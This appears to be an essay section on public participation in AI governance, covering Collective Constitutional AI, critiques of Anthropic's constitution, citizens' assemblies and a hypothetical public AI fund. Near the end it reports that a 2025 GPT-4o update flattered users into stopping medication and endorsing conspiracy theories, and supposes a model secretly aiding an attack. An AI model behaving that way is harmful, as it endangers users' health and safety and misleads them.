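In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The 1,002 participants resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region, but the organisers left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not meet, which left 275 statements.

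To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution, equivalent to roughly 85 percent support in each group. A statement backed by 95 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one would score 0.57 and fail, although about 83 percent of all participants supported it.

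*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority large enough to form its own group, but not a small minority whose members are spread across both groups, such as people with a rare disability.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did as well as the other model in mathematics and language. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that public input is practical than that it controls a model's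 behaviour.

The participants considered only how a chatbot should behave, not whether a company should release a model or how much it should spend on safety. Bachmann and colleagues would involve the public earlier, letting them help decide whether developers should build a system for a particular use.

### Can a company give itself public authority?

Anthropic's 79-page constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, does not refer to the 2023 experiment, according to the law professor Gilad Abiri. His paper *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a company cannot acquire democratic authority by publishing its principles, however thoughtful they are. Anthropic wrote the document, ranked its own instructions above those of its customers, and exempted some specialised models, including ones for the military. The public can read the constitution but had no part in authorising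 it and cannot require Anthropic to change it.

Abiri also worries that a thorough company document makes questions look settled when legislatures should still be debating them. Abiri's proposal would let citizens help draft principles for AI. Public institutions would have to adopt these principles and require companies to train their models to follow them.

A defender of exercises like Anthropic's could reply that legitimacy is a matter of degree, as Hart and colleagues also assume, and that a company has more legitimacy if it asks a representative sample of the public than if it asks only its employees. Huang and colleagues add that people may accept principles they dislike if everyone had an equal chance to influence them. Written principles also let the public see and debate a model's values, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes, which is much harder when the values come from thousands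 of separate ratings by paid workers. In addition, no single legislature represents all of Claude's users, who live in dozens of countries.

This is a good defence of asking the public, but it doesn't answer Abiri's main objection. Anthropic chose the subject in 2023, helped decide which statements to remove, and could ignore the result. The participants had no way to object when the company later wrote a new constitution without them. Abiri exaggerates the disagreement by treating a 50 percent overlap as a 50 percent divergence, because an idea can be missing from one list without anybody opposing it. Still, a public body that used the same method and had a legal duty to respond would have a much stronger claim to authority.

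### What happens to an assembly's advice

Citizens' assemblies let people question experts and change their minds before they decide. Belgium's government convened one on AI in 2024, with 60 people chosen by lot. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University surveyed 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States before and after they studied and discussed AI chatbots, a method called deliberative polling. In both cases, participants could only advise the government or company.

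A Norwegian assembly is more relevant to a public fund. From January to April 2025, 56 people chosen by lot discussed the future of the Oil Fund (DemNext, *Norway's citizens want to share their fortune with future generations*, 2025). They said the fund should invest more in tackling problems such as climate change and disease, even if it earned less (Reuters, *How should Norway spend its cash?*, 2025). This suggests that citizens who own a fund together do not always put returns first.

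Seven nonprofits organised the assembly, so the government had no duty to reply to it. The members asked politicians to commit to assessing what assemblies recommend, and 89 percent of them wanted parliament to make assemblies permanent if they proved effective, according to Mehr Demokratie's *What to do with 1.7 trillion euros?*. By contrast, when parliament requested a review of the fund's ethics rules that November, the government appointed a committee three days later, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025).

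### Illustration: an annual assembly for a public AI fund

Suppose Congress has created a public fund that owns voting shares in AI companies. The hypothetical design below adapts Hart and colleagues' plan for assemblies of investors in private index funds.

> Each autumn, a public statistics office draws an assembly of 150 adults by lot, so that together they resemble the population in age, sex, region and education. At a first weekend meeting, the members choose at least two topics and elect ten members to select experts and evidence. After a month of reading and online briefings, they meet for a second weekend and adopt guidelines for the fund's votes. Each guideline needs the support of at least 90 members, or 60 percent. The fund must follow the guidelines or publish detailed reasons for departing from them before it votes. The next year's assembly reviews the fund's votes, and if it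 adopts a rejected guideline again, the fund must follow it.

Hart and colleagues would give larger investors more lottery tickets, but in a public fund every adult should get one ticket. They would also let the fund overrule the assembly every year, as long as it explained why. The fifth rule is stricter, because officials could delay a guideline they disliked but could not ignore it forever. It also gives the assembly a way to impose consequences, which Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

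The 60 percent threshold reduces the risk that an unrepresentative sample adopts a guideline most of the public doesn't support. If 49 percent of the public supported a guideline, a simple majority of 150 randomly chosen people would adopt it about a third of the time. With a 60 percent threshold, the chance is below 1 percent. However, a guideline that 55 percent of the public supported would pass only about one time in eight. The threshold therefore favours the fund's existing policy, which may be the riskier choice if that policy is to trust a company's managers.

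Hart and colleagues estimate that each person who attends both weekends would cost about $4,400, or $660,000 for 150 people, not including experts and staff. A fund with $50 billion in shares could easily afford this.

The assembly could also adopt guidelines for purchases and grants. It might ask agencies to buy models only from companies that share their safety staff's written advice, or to hold back part of a grant until outside evaluators have tested a model. Each agency would have to add the condition to its contracts or publish its reasons for refusing. Agencies sign too many contracts for an assembly to follow, so this duty should cover only large deals with frontier companies. Congress would need to authorise any condition that affected a supplier's other customers.

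### Weaknesses of the design

Most members would know little about AI, and two weekends would not teach them to judge a safety test. They could leave measuring the risk to evaluators and decide how much of it the public should accept for the sake of better products. The bigger danger is that experts could steer the members by choosing what they read, so the members would choose the experts themselves. Because they might not know whom to ask, staff could give them a long list of candidates that included both company scientists and critics.

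A vague guideline such as "put safety first" would let the fund do almost anything, while a very detailed one could become outdated before the next assembly met. The members could avoid both problems by tying a guideline to an event, such as an objection from the safety staff, rather than to a test score.

If the assembly met only in autumn, it could not react to a surprise in March. The ten elected members could stay on call and advise the fund within days, but ten people are easier to lobby than 150 and less representative. AI agents could consult the whole assembly quickly. Anthis and colleagues suggest using them for decisions that depend on information a company cannot share with the public, such as unpublished test results. But the members could not then check what their agents had learned or why the agents had voted as they did. It would be safer to use agents for advice and keep the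 binding votes for people.

Companies would have strong reasons to influence the members, because 90 votes could affect billions of dollars. The organisers could keep the members' names private until the final vote and ban them from accepting gifts or jobs from AI companies. A new draw each year would also make building long relationships with members pointless. But many members would probably ask a chatbot to explain the issues, and the chatbot's maker might be a company whose shares the fund owned. Printed briefings and human advisers would reduce this risk but not remove it.

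Officials could also try to manipulate the process. A president who wanted a friendly assembly might pressure the office that ran the draw. The office could publish its selection method and let outside statisticians check that it had followed the rules.

An assembly's main advantage over pass-through voting is that it does not need millions of people to vote. It still depends on invited people agreeing to serve, and those who accept may trust government more or have more free time than those who refuse, even if the two groups match in age and education. Paying members and covering their childcare and travel costs would help more people accept. But an American adult would have only about a one in 1.8 million chance of serving in a given year, and nobody could vote a member out. Because other citizens would have to accept decisions by people they had not chosen, the organisers should publish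 the evidence and the arguments on both sides along with the result.

### The release case

Suppose the fund holds half of the company's votes, and last autumn's assembly told it to vote against any director who approves a release over the safety staff's written objection before outside evaluators have reported. If the company schedules such a release for three weeks away, the fund can warn the directors that same day, without waiting for a new assembly, that it will vote against them if they go ahead. The directors would keep their seats until the next annual meeting, but they would probably take the warning seriously because the fund holds half the votes. If it held only 5 percent, they could safely ignore it.

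The fund also has to know that the safety staff objected. It could learn this from a director it had helped to elect, or from an agency whose contract required the company to share the staff's advice. The assembly's guidelines for purchases could therefore make its guidelines for votes more effective.

The president might want the model released and press the fund to stay silent. Under the fourth rule, the fund would have to explain its silence only before its next vote, which could be months after the release. Congress could require the fund, if it decided not to warn the directors, to publish its reasons within three days of learning about an objection. Voters would then have more than two weeks to respond, provided the fund learned of the objection promptly.

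A consultation or poll could also fit into three weeks, but neither would settle the dispute. In Verasight's survey, 81 percent supported letting the federal government block a release if an AI system "is found to pose a risk". The company and its safety staff disagree about how serious the risk is, and the public would not have seen the test results.

Once a model is released, its users can report problems themselves. In April 2025, users complained that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026). Complaints worked quickly because many users could see the problem and OpenAI could still switch the update off. They would be much less effective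 against a model that secretly helped a few people plan an attack, or one whose weights the company had already published.
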